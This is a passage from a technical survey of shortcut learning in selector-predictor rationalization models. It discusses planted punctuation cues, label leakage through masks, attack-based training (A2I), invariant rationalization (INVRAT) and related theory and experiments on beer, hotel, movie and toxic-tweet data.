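When several sentences predict the label almost equally well, the outcome can depend on which cue the predictor learns first. The same paper tested this in the Beer-Biased experiment. The experimenters put a comma or a full stop at the start of every beer review, so that the mark agreed with the aroma or palate label in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. The mark is easy to learn, and it is in the first sentence, which almost never contains the right evidence for these two ratings.

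The table compares the original design with A2R, which adds an attention-based predictor during training. It uses the same measures as the Beer-Skewed table.

| Aspect and agreement rate | Original: accuracy | Original: F1 | Original: first | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 | A2R: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 70% | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Aroma, 75% | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
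| Aroma, 80% | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate, 70% | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 | 83.5 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Palate, 75% | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| Palate, 80% | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

On palate with an 80% cue, the original design selected the first sentence in every review, while A2R selected it in 29.6% of them. The original design also failed abruptly. On aroma, it selected the first sentence in a quarter of reviews at a 75% agreement rate and in practically all of them at 80%. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points between the two rates, so it barely indicated the failure.

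The experimenters kept the planted cue weaker than the real evidence, which gives about 84% accuracy on palate in ordinary training, so the right sentence was still the best choice under the MMI criterion. The original design probably failed because its predictor learned the punctuation early and interlocking then kept the selector on the first sentence. Beer-Biased tests whether a model can escape a bad optimum, not whether it avoids a shortcut that predicts better than the evidence.

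Even so, the two designs were closer in accuracy than the agreement rates suggest. The first sentence also describes how the beer looks, which helps to predict the palate rating. The original design reached 82.0% accuracy using only that sentence, including the mark. A2R selected other sentences for about 70% of reviews and reached 83.6%.

### Correlations that the selector creates

In both cases, the misleading cue was already in the data. Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can produce one even in clean data. In their example, which they admit is cherry-picked, the original design selected a single full stop from a review with a positive appearance rating. Positive and negative reviews both contain full stops, so a full stop does not indicate the rating. But if the selector takes full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones, the predictor can learn that a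 full stop means "positive."

Imagine 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each containing both a full stop and a comma. The selector passes on the full stop from 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and the comma from the rest. In the predictor's input, a full stop now signals a positive label with 80% reliability, although in the reviews themselves it is worthless. If $t$ is such a trivial pattern and $g$ is the selector, then

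$$P(Y=1 \mid t) = P(Y=1), \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(Y=1 \mid Z=t,\, g) \neq P(Y=1).$$

The MMI criterion concerns the link between text and label in the data, $P(Y \mid Z)$. But the predictor learns from text chosen by a particular selector, so it estimates $P(Y \mid Z, g)$. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked this difference, which training can widen. If the selector happens at first to pick slightly more full stops from positive reviews than from negative ones, the predictor starts to associate full stops with positive labels. The selector can then reduce the loss further by picking even more full stops from positive reviews and fewer from negative ones.

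The suspicion came from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep 10% of the text, with no incentive to choose anything useful. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments reached about 95% accuracy on aroma, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full reviews. That second predictor got only about 58% right on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment.

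This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The predictor did not match its 95% on the validation reviews, so it may have memorized its training fragments. The selector never learned from the labels, so the test can't show the selector and predictor reinforcing each other. The full-review predictor had also not trained on fragments, which may have lowered its score.

### Testing the predictor with an attack

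A more direct check uses a second selector as an attacker, which tries to select text from a review that makes the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive," the attacker can succeed by selecting just a full stop from a negative review.

Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable attacker $g_a$ exists for any trivial pattern, provided that the attacker can follow any selection rule. A trivial pattern occurs in texts with either label, so the attacker can select it from positive and negative texts in any proportion and give $P(Y=1 \mid Z=t, g_a)$ any value between 0 and 1. For example, selecting full stops from 20 positive and 80 negative reviews makes the value 0.2, the reverse of what the predictor learned. No attacker can reverse the meaning of real evidence that never occurs in negative reviews, because there are no negative reviews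 to select it from.

The proposed correction, A2I (short for "attack to inspection and instruction"), builds this attack into training. With two labels, it alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to select text $Z_a$ that leads the predictor to the opposite label, by minimizing $\ell(1-Y, f(Z_a))$.
2. The selector and predictor minimize the usual loss $\ell(Y, f(Z))$. The predictor also minimizes $\ell([0.5, 0.5], f(Z_a))$, which pushes its output on the attacker's text toward even odds.

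An obvious worry is that many reviews contain mixed opinions. If a negative review praises the staff, the attacker can select the praise, and the second step then trains the predictor to treat it as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this could go. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive texts from which the selector takes the praise, and $P_2$ the share of negative texts from which the attacker takes it. The predictor's probability of "positive" for such praise then settles at

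$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)},$$

which is at least 0.75 as long as praise is at least as common in positive texts as in negative ones. The predictor would still read praise as positive, though less confidently.

A2I makes the trivial pattern less useful than evidence that is rare in texts with the opposite label, but does not erase the pattern. Every review contains a full stop, so if the selector always takes it from positive reviews and the attacker always takes it from negative ones, the formula gives a probability of 0.75 for the full stop as well. For praise that the attacker finds only a tenth as often as the selector does, the probability is 0.95, so switching to praise improves the selector's result.

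A shortcut already in the data gets the same advantage as real evidence. At the strongest setting in Zhou and colleagues' Yelp data, no five-star review opens with a city. An attacker can't select a city opening from a five-star review, so the correction doesn't remove the link between city openings and ratings. Liu and colleagues target only correlations that the selector creates, and they use a version of the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed much of the correlation between aspects.

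On those reviews, they compared the original design with and without A2I. The table gives F1 against the gold rationales, first without and then with the correction:

| Share of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

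The overlap improved in all nine settings, by 4.4 points on average, and accuracy rose in eight and stayed the same in the ninth. On hotel reviews, the gain was about 5 points for location and cleanliness and 13.6 points for service. A2I also improved FR, a stronger model in which the selector and predictor share an encoder, by 3.0 points on average across the nine beer settings. Each result comes from a single random start, and Guerreiro and Martins found differences between starts far larger than 4 points. So no single result is reliable, but the gains are so consistent that luck is unlikely to explain the overall improvement.

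The attacks succeeded at a very high rate against the original design and about half the time, no better than chance, against the corrected one. These success rates are less conclusive than the overlap scores. The correction trains the predictor to give even odds on exactly this kind of text, so a rate of about 50% mainly shows that the training worked. Some of the successful attacks on the original design may also have selected real opinions. For example, a review that praises a beer's appearance can complain about its taste, and an attacker that selects the complaint would count as successful.

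### When the selector works out the label first

A full stop that means "positive" is one example of a broader problem. The selector reads the whole text and is often as powerful as the predictor, so it could work out the label itself and signal it through the rationale. The predictor would then only decode the signal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. The signal could be the position of the selected words, their number, or an arbitrary code such as commas for one label and full stops for the other.

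*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build such a model deliberately. An ordinary full-context classifier first predicts whether a text is positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor learns to count the words. The model is as accurate as the full-context classifier and just as exposed to shortcuts, although its predictor receives at most two words.

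A reader would soon notice that something was wrong with those rationales. But the selector can instead pass on the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on what the full-context classifier predicts. These rationales look sensible, yet the full-context classifier still makes the decision. Zheng and colleagues argue that training the selector to include all the relevant text doesn't help, because the selector can add that text to the original signal.

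Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals in three existing models. They trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on IMDB movie reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% of the time on a news dataset with four topics, where guessing gives 25%. On a dataset of medical evidence with three labels, it did no better than guessing. In another test, they used only the length of the rationale and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. These predicted the design's decisions on the news dataset 46.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the same counts from the full text.

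These results show that masks carry information about the decision, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, they don't show that the predictors use it. Masks could also carry this information without the selector encoding the decision in them. A mask reveals the length of the text, and positive reviews might be longer or tend to have their verdict in a different place. The scores are also far below what these models achieve with the words, so the mask alone can't account for most of their accuracy.

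A second failure, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the dominant selector, matters more for shortcuts because the selected words look like real evidence. They imagine a reviewer who found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was only disappointed that it was so short. In the training data, "Iran" predicts negative reviews better than "disappointed" does. But the selector has also learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid citing the country as a reason. It therefore passes on "disappointed," but only when it has already used "Iran" to decide that the review is negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive.

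In this example, the shortcut "Iran" never reaches the predictor but changes the mask, so the certification of exclusion doesn't protect against it. Overlap with gold rationales wouldn't reveal the problem, since a human annotator might well have marked "disappointed" too. An anti-test set that reversed the link between the country and the label could reveal it.

Zheng and colleagues show how hard it is to tell what a selector responds to. In short movie-review sentences, they replaced one word with a synonym and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. For the first model, more than 70% of these changes came from replacing a word it had not selected. In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to sentences and got 45 of 80 right, about what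 guessing would produce. Unstable selections make it difficult for a person reading rationales to rule out that the selector is signaling the label, though they don't prove that it is.

### Detecting or preventing the signal

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to predict before selecting. The model predicts a label from the full text, selects words that support it, and then checks that those words alone lead to the same label. The selector can't influence the prediction because it has already been made. Zheng and colleagues disagree and argue that selection should come first. Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy doesn't protect against shortcuts, because the model has access to every misleading sentence when it predicts.

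Another approach keeps the usual order but stops the predictor from learning a code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show how powerful such a code can be. They trained L2X, an existing selection method, to recognize handwritten digits from a single pixel. It was right 96% of the time, because the selector recognized the digit and used the pixel's position to pass it to the predictor. They also prove that with joint training and a penalty on the number of selected features, the optimal selector passes on at most one feature. This holds if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels.

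A second proof by Jethani and colleagues describes a case close to the dominant selector. Some features matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. At the optimum, a jointly trained selector uses the blood test to choose between the scan and the X-ray but never includes the test in its selection.

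The EVAL-X check trains a separate evaluator on random selections, keeping each feature with probability 0.5 regardless of the input. Random selections contain no code, so the evaluator can't learn one. If the model's own predictor can classify from a rationale but the evaluator can't, the selector was probably signaling. A related method, REAL-X, also trains the model's predictor on random selections, so the selector has to choose text that is informative in itself.

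This works against codes based on position, but less well against a selector that signals the label with real opinion words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a simple way to pass the check, which is to select the words most strongly associated with the label that a model predicted from the full text. With ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per movie review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, high enough that the check didn't flag a code. Those words also predict the label in random selections, so the evaluator stays accurate when the selector uses them. For the same reason, EVAL-X can't identify a shortcut that is present in the data. An evaluator trained on the Yelp reviews would learn that city names predict low ratings.

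Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a stricter definition. A selector has no label leakage if knowing that it made the selection adds nothing to what the selected text already says about the label:

$$P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y \mid Z, g).$$

Liu and colleagues' full-stop example also violates this equation. Oosterhuis and colleagues add a second requirement, that the selection must not reveal anything about the unselected features either. They prove that both requirements hold exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected features.

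They give a small example of a selector that breaks this rule. Two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. If both are 1, the selector shows only the first. If exactly one is 1, it shows only the second, and if both are 0, it shows nothing. The predictor can always get the sum right, although it never sees more than one feature, because the selector's choice of what to show reveals the sum.

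Ordinary sentence selectors generally fail this test. Suppose a selector compares all the sentences in a review and passes on the one with the highest score. Whether it picks the sentence about the broth then depends on the sentences it leaves out. According to Oosterhuis and colleagues, no existing method met their condition. They propose one that does, called SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion). It starts with everything hidden and reveals the input in rounds. In each round, the selector chooses what to reveal next, or whether to stop, based only on what is already visible, and it can't hide anything again. The selector can't leak information about the hidden text because it has never had access to that text.

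This guarantee makes selection harder for text. The selector must make its first choice before seeing any of the review, so it can't skim for the sentence about food. It may need to reveal several irrelevant sentences before it reaches a useful one, and they all stay in the rationale. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR combines high accuracy with small selections, and their framework isn't limited to one kind of data. With SUWR, the Tokyo sentence in a restaurant review could influence the prediction only if it was part of the rationale, where a reader could see it. But SUWR doesn't keep that sentence out, and if city names help to predict the rating, training still rewards the selector for stopping there.

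## Can comparing data from different sources teach the selector to reject shortcuts?

Suppose one review website asks only unhappy customers which city they are in, while another asks everyone. City names predict low ratings on the first website but not on the second, whereas remarks about the broth predict the rating on both. By comparing the two websites, a selector could learn to reject the city names, even if nobody has labeled them as irrelevant.

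Each website is an environment. A feature is invariant if a given value of the feature implies the same probability of each label in every environment. The approach assumes that true causes are invariant and that shortcuts usually aren't.

### How a second environment breaks the tie

Chang and colleagues add a second environment to their beer example, in which three sentences predicted the smell rating equally well. The only change is that the smell sentence is favorable in 60% of reviews instead of 50%, as it might be for a brewery whose beers smell better. The table shows how often a favorable sentence goes with a positive label and an unfavorable one with a negative label.

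| Sentence | First environment: favorable | First: unfavorable | Second environment: favorable | Second: unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, smell (cause) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| $X_2$, overall impression (effect) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| $X_3$, palate (correlate) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.883 |

Only the smell sentence keeps its values. The overall impression is an effect of the rating, so what it implies about the rating depends on how common positive ratings are. In the second environment, their share rises to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and Bayes' rule gives

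$$P(Y=1 \mid X_2=1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.58}{0.9 \times 0.58 + 0.1 \times 0.42} \approx 0.926.$$

These differences are tiny. In an even mix of the two environments, the smell sentence leaves 0.4690 bits of uncertainty about the label and the overall impression leaves 0.4673, so the MMI criterion would narrowly favor the overall impression. Knowing which environment a review came from removes another 0.0017 bits for the overall impression and nothing for the smell sentence. This reduction is the only sign that the overall impression is not the cause, and distinguishing it from chance would take several thousand reviews, even with the sentences already coded as clean zeros and ones.

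### INVRAT

Chang and colleagues built this comparison into a training method called INVRAT, short for invariant rationalization. It keeps the MMI criterion but adds a condition: once the rationale $Z$ is known, the environment $E$ must add no information about the label. In terms of uncertainty, this means

$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z).$$

Training can't enforce this condition directly, so INVRAT uses two predictors to estimate the two sides:

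1. The selector reads the text and passes on a rationale.
2. The environment-agnostic predictor $f_i$ predicts the label from the rationale alone, with a loss $\mathcal{L}_i$.
3. The environment-aware predictor $f_e$ receives the same rationale and is also told which environment the text came from. Its loss is $\mathcal{L}_e$.

Each predictor minimizes its own loss. The selector minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\, h(\mathcal{L}_i - \mathcal{L}_e),$$

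where $h$ is an increasing function, such as $h(t) = t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At its best, the environment-aware predictor can't do worse than the other one, since it could simply ignore the extra information. If it does better, the rationale contains something whose meaning depends on the environment, and the selector pays for the gap. After training, the model uses only the selector and the environment-agnostic predictor, so new texts need no environment label.

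In the toy example with $h(t) = t$, the smell sentence has the lower total only if the weight $\lambda$ is about 1 or more. With a smaller $\lambda$, the small advantage of the overall impression outweighs its penalty.

In principle, the penalty also discourages the dominant selector that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, which passed "disappointed" to the predictor only after using "Iran" to decide that a review was negative. If the link between "Iran" and the label differs between environments, then how reliably the selected word "disappointed" predicts the label also differs. The environment-aware predictor can use that difference, which raises the penalty.

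### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues also prove that the cause is the safest rationale. Their theorem imagines an adversary who designs the test environment. The adversary can choose how often smell sentences are favorable ($\pi_1$), how the overall impression depends on the smell sentence and the label ($\pi_2$), and how the palate sentence depends on the other two ($\pi_3$). But it can't change how the label depends on the smell sentence. Among all subsets of the three sentences, the smell sentence alone solves

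$$\min_{Z} \max_{\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3} \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(Z; \pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3).$$

The proof uses the fact that the adversary can turn the overall impression and the palate sentence into pure noise. A predictor that learned to use them then has a loss at least as high as one that uses only the smell sentence, which still predicts correctly 90% of the time.

The theorem assumes the causal structure of the toy example, sufficient training data, a powerful enough predictor that doesn't use the environment label, and training that reaches the global optimum. The theorem proves which rationale is best in the worst case, but not that INVRAT will find it from a given set of training environments.

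A model designed for the worst case can be less accurate when the worst case doesn't occur. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels in photos. Cows stand on grass and camels on sand in 95% of photos from one environment and 70% from another. An invariant model ignores the background because its reliability varies. That is the best choice if the pattern reverses completely, but it can reduce accuracy wherever the background predicts the right animal more than half the time.

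### Planted punctuation in movie reviews

Chang and colleagues first tested INVRAT on IMDB movie reviews with a planted shortcut. They split the training reviews at random into two environments and added a comma or a full stop that matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test data, the punctuation matched the label only 10% or 30% of the time.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the mark selected |
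|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| INVRAT | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0.00% |

INVRAT never selected the planted mark, and its test accuracy was almost 15 points higher than the original design's. The original design selected the mark in most reviews but can't have relied on it alone, because its accuracy would then have been about 20%. It presumably combined the mark with real opinions.

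The conditions were nearly ideal, though. The environments differed by 20 percentage points in exactly the link that INVRAT was supposed to reject. Chang and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ and the number of training epochs on validation data in which the mark agreed with the label half the time, so it didn't help predict the label. Both models had this advantage. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build such a validation set.

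### Correlated ratings in beer reviews

The second experiment used a correlation already in the data, between ratings for different aspects of a beer. Lei and colleagues had chosen reviews in which this correlation was weaker, but Chang and colleagues deliberately trained on reviews in which it was strong.

To create the environments, they predicted each review's rating for the target aspect from its ratings for the other aspects, leaving out the overall rating. The quarter of reviews with the smallest prediction errors supplied the first environment, and the next quarter supplied the second. Each environment contained 5,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. The validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors, where the other aspects' ratings predict the target rating less accurately.

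The table compares INVRAT with the original design and with the three-player model from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. That model adds a predictor that reads only the unselected words, and the selector is trained to leave no useful information in them. Each cell gives validation accuracy, then F1 against the gold rationales.

| Aspect and rationale length | Original design | Three-player model | INVRAT |
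|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | 75.20 / 8.07 | 77.55 / 9.50 | 75.65 / 29.43 |
| Appearance, 20 words | 77.70 / 12.31 | 82.56 / 14.47 | 81.30 / 53.48 |
| Appearance, 30 words | 81.65 / 29.29 | 80.55 / 14.03 | 82.85 / 60.70 |
| Aroma, 10 words | 75.30 / 20.30 | 80.75 / 32.57 | 77.95 / 32.36 |
| Aroma, 20 words | 78.85 / 34.25 | 82.95 / 35.81 | 81.90 / 42.62 |
| Aroma, 30 words | 83.10 / 48.02 | 84.40 / 39.67 | 84.40 / 53.75 |
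| Palate, 10 words | 75.00 / 21.40 | 76.60 / 10.65 | 76.10 / 24.86 |
| Palate, 20 words | 77.10 / 21.60 | 79.75 / 22.63 | 80.45 / 48.00 |
| Palate, 30 words | 78.55 / 24.47 | 81.85 / 28.18 | 81.00 / 33.87 |

INVRAT had the best overlap with the human annotations in eight of the nine settings and was 0.21 points behind in the ninth. The improvement was largest on the appearance aspect, where the other two models mostly selected the wrong text. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers also guessed the target aspect most accurately from INVRAT's rationales.

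The three-player model, however, was the most accurate in six settings and tied with INVRAT in a seventh. With 20-word rationales for the appearance aspect, it was 1.3 points more accurate than INVRAT, although its overlap with the gold rationales was 39 points lower. Correlations between aspects were weaker in the validation reviews than in the training reviews, but probably not weak enough to lower the accuracy of a model that relied on the wrong sentence. INVRAT found better evidence here, but without a test set that reverses the correlation, it's unclear how much that protected it against shortcuts.

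INVRAT's advantage may also depend on how the environments were set up. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) compared INVRAT and other models with their own model, ConRAT, on 60,000 beer reviews, without removing the correlations between aspects. ConRAT selects several excerpts about different topics and learns only from the overall rating. They report that it outperformed models trained separately on each aspect. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) shows one review in which INVRAT selected the wrong text for palate and taste. INVRAT was designed to prevent this type of error, though a single review is only an illustration.

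### Toxic tweets

Classifiers that detect toxic language often flag harmless tweets because they mention a minority or contain features of African American English. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applied INVRAT to this problem, using a dataset of about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 nontoxic tweets.

They had no separate sources to compare, so they built environments from the cues themselves. One version used a word list to sort tweets by whether they contained inoffensive identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim," offensive identity terms, swear words, or none of these. The other used an automatic classifier to sort tweets by dialect into African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. The selector and both predictors were RoBERTa models.

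The table gives the F1 score on all test tweets, followed by the false positive rate for each group, which is the share of the group's nontoxic tweets that the model flagged as toxic. The values are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | F1, all tweets | Identity terms | Offensive identity terms | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
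| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| INVRAT, word-list environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| INVRAT, dialect environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Both versions of INVRAT cut false positives on tweets with inoffensive identity terms by more than half, while lowering overall F1 by 0.7 points. Deleting the listed words more than doubled these false positives. But INVRAT's F1 on this group of tweets fell from 90.1 to 85.5 in one version and 85.9 in the other. Since false positives also fell, the models must have missed more of the toxic tweets in the group. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the drop may come from the group's small size and from labeling problems.

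Part of the improvement may come from how they chose which saved version of each model to test. For INVRAT, they took the versions with a development F1 within three points of the best, then picked the one with the lowest false positive rate. They describe this rule only for INVRAT. If they chose the ordinary model by F1 alone, the comparison favors INVRAT. The figures for offensive identity terms are also very uncertain, because they differ by multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that this group had only about 14 nontoxic tweets.

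The word-list version raised false positives on African American English from 16.9% to 19.6%, so rejecting one shortcut can make another worse. The dialect version did as well or better on all three kinds of listed words, though its environments were not based on those words.

One possible explanation is a loophole in the invariance condition. A rationale that reveals the environment satisfies the condition automatically, because the environment label then adds no information. For example, suppose 90% of tweets with a swear word are toxic, compared with 20% of other tweets, and the environment label records whether a tweet contains a swear word. If the rationale omits the word, the label still gives the environment-aware predictor an advantage, so the selector is penalized. Including the word gives both predictors the same information and removes the penalty. Environments defined by a listed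 word can therefore reward the selector for choosing that word. Dialect is harder to infer from a short selection, so the loophole should matter less for environments defined by dialect. This explanation fits the small change for swear words in the word-list version, but not the large improvement for inoffensive identity terms.

Another concern is that, in the examples, the selector often passed no text to the predictor for clearly harmless tweets, and the predictor labeled them "nontoxic." The empty rationale then encodes the label, which the selector has worked out from the full text.

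### Where environments come from

Chang and colleagues suggest beer brand as a natural way to divide the data into environments, because some brands look better and others taste better. Other datasets could be divided by website, hospital or year. A division is useful only if the relation between shortcuts and the label changes across environments while the relation between the real evidence and the label stays the same, and training does not check whether this holds.

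Even routine data preparation can break this requirement. Balancing the labels within each environment, as Chang and colleagues did for the beer reviews, would mean discarding some positive reviews from the second environment of the toy example. The overall impression would then predict the label with a probability of 0.9 in both environments. But in the second environment, a favorable smell sentence would imply a positive label with a probability of 0.867, and an unfavorable one would imply a negative label with a probability of 0.926. INVRAT's penalty would therefore favor the overall impression, which is an effect of the label, because the smell sentence that causes the label now looks less stable. This may not have happened in the actual beer experiment, where the environments differed mainly in how strongly the aspects were correlated.

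When no natural division is available, an algorithm can try to infer one. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts from a trained reference model and looks for the division of the data that makes the model's predictions least stable. If the model relies entirely on a shortcut, the ideal division puts examples where the shortcut agrees with the label in one environment and examples where it disagrees in the other.

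This works only if the reference model has learned the shortcut rather than the real evidence. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the examples and their labels alone can't settle which is which. In their counterexample, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another 85% of the time. There are two possible explanations:

- The first feature is the cause. The second is spurious and agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
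- The second feature is the cause. The first is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

When each environment contributes equally, both explanations produce exactly the same combined data, so no amount of it would let an algorithm tell them apart. If each example is labeled with its environment, the algorithm only has to check which feature's agreement rate is the same in every environment.

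Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with colored handwritten digits. When the digit's shape was the real evidence and its color the shortcut, inferred environments gave a test accuracy of 67.2%, about the same as the 66.4% with true environment labels. When they swapped the roles of color and shape, accuracy was 17.8% with inferred environments and 84.7% with true labels. The inference method in effect treated the stronger cue as the shortcut, which was correct only in the first test. As a compromise, they proposed using additional information, such as the time or place of each example, to learn how to divide the data into environments, and derived conditions under which this works.

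### When the shortcut is equally strong everywhere

If the planted punctuation had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both IMDB environments, knowing the environment would not have helped INVRAT's second predictor. With no gap between the two predictors to penalize, INVRAT would have followed the same criterion as the original design, no matter how much data it had.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model with linear relationships and normally distributed variables. They prove that no amount of data can identify the invariant part if the label shifts the spurious features by the same amount in every environment. If the shifts differ, then under some further conditions the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts the number to a quarter.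 A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

Two environments may also be too few when there are many shortcuts. In the same model, a sufficient condition for exposing every spurious direction requires more environments than there are such directions. Fewer can be enough if the shortcuts have a simpler structure. Each INVRAT experiment used two environments.

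Experiments support the role of diversity less clearly than theory does. Zhou, Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method for full-context models from which INVRAT takes its principle. On colored digits, IRM's accuracy in the worst group rose from 61% with no diversity to 84% with high diversity. But ordinary training also improved, from 54% to 76%, so IRM's lead hardly changed. On two photo datasets, the "high diversity" setting also removed the bias that the environments shared, and IRM's lead shrank from 6 points to 1 or 2. None of these datasets contained text. Their advice is still sensible. They suggest measuring, before training, how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and looking for more varied sources if it hardly varies.

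Even with suitable environments, finding the invariant features can be computationally hard. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same useful linear predictor in two environments. No efficient algorithm can therefore answer this question in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem remains hard when the relevant statistics are known exactly and the invariant solution is unique. Zhou, Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under an additional assumption about the hardness of a related problem.

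These are worst-case results about choosing a fixed set of variables, which differs from choosing a sentence in a review, so they don't show that INVRAT fails on ordinary text. But they undermine its theory's assumption that training reaches the global optimum, because no efficient training method can guarantee this for invariance problems in general.

Tests of IRM on language tasks suggest that partial success is more typical than the clean result on IMDB. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) added a marker to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled like MNLI. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. On test data where the marker never agreed with the label, an ordinary BERT model scored 79.2%, while a BERT model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM scored 83.5%, recovering less than half of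 the difference.

When the shortcut was a natural one, in which cues in the second sentence predict the label, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where those cues mislead, but lowered it from 84.5% to 82.6% on examples without such cues. IRM did best when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. With smaller training sets, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

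The simplified penalty used in IRM's practical version may partly explain the problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this penalty can miss invariant features even on very simple problems. INVRAT doesn't have that flaw because it compares two trained predictors instead, and a selector may find it easier to drop a planted token completely than a model that reads everything would. But INVRAT, like IRM, depends on environments that vary the shortcut it needs to reject. When Dranker and colleagues trained a model with IRM on environments that varied one measure of word overlap, then tested it on the differently constructed sentence pairs of HANS, it did worse than a model trained the ordinary way.

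## Can shortcuts be rejected without environment labels?

INVRAT needs environment labels, which many datasets lack. Lin and colleagues proved that no method can tell from examples and their labels alone which feature is the shortcut, so a method without environments needs another source of information. Some methods make specific assumptions about how the labels arose. Others use human annotations or altered copies of the training texts.

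### Is each selected word needed?

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents causal rationalization (CR), which assumes that people label a text in two steps. They mark the important words, then judge the text from those words alone. Under this assumption, the selection of words causes the label, and CR examines how the label would change if the selection were different.

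Take a text $x$ with label $y$ and mask $m$. Let $Y(m)$ be the label that the text would get from the words in $m$, and let $m^{(j)}$ be the same mask with the entry for word $j$ flipped. CR gives each selected word a conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency:

$$\text{CPNS}_j = P\left(Y(m) = y \ \text{ and } \ Y(m^{(j)}) \neq y \mid X = x\right).$$

A word scores high if the selection leads to the right label with the word and to a wrong label without it.

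Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so CR estimates them with the predictor, which reads the rationale once with the word and once without it. Suppose the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.9 with "superb" and 0.6 without it. Even if the label would stay right without the word only in cases where it was also right with it, that leaves a probability of 0.3 that the word made the difference. The general lower bound is

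$$\max\left(0,\; P(Y=y \mid m, x) - P(Y=y \mid m^{(j)}, x)\right).$$

The difference equals the true score if keeping a selected word never turns a right label into a wrong one (monotonicity). A negative review that praises the view and condemns the food can violate monotonicity, so CR uses the lower bound. It still assumes that the text contains everything that influences both the selection and the label.

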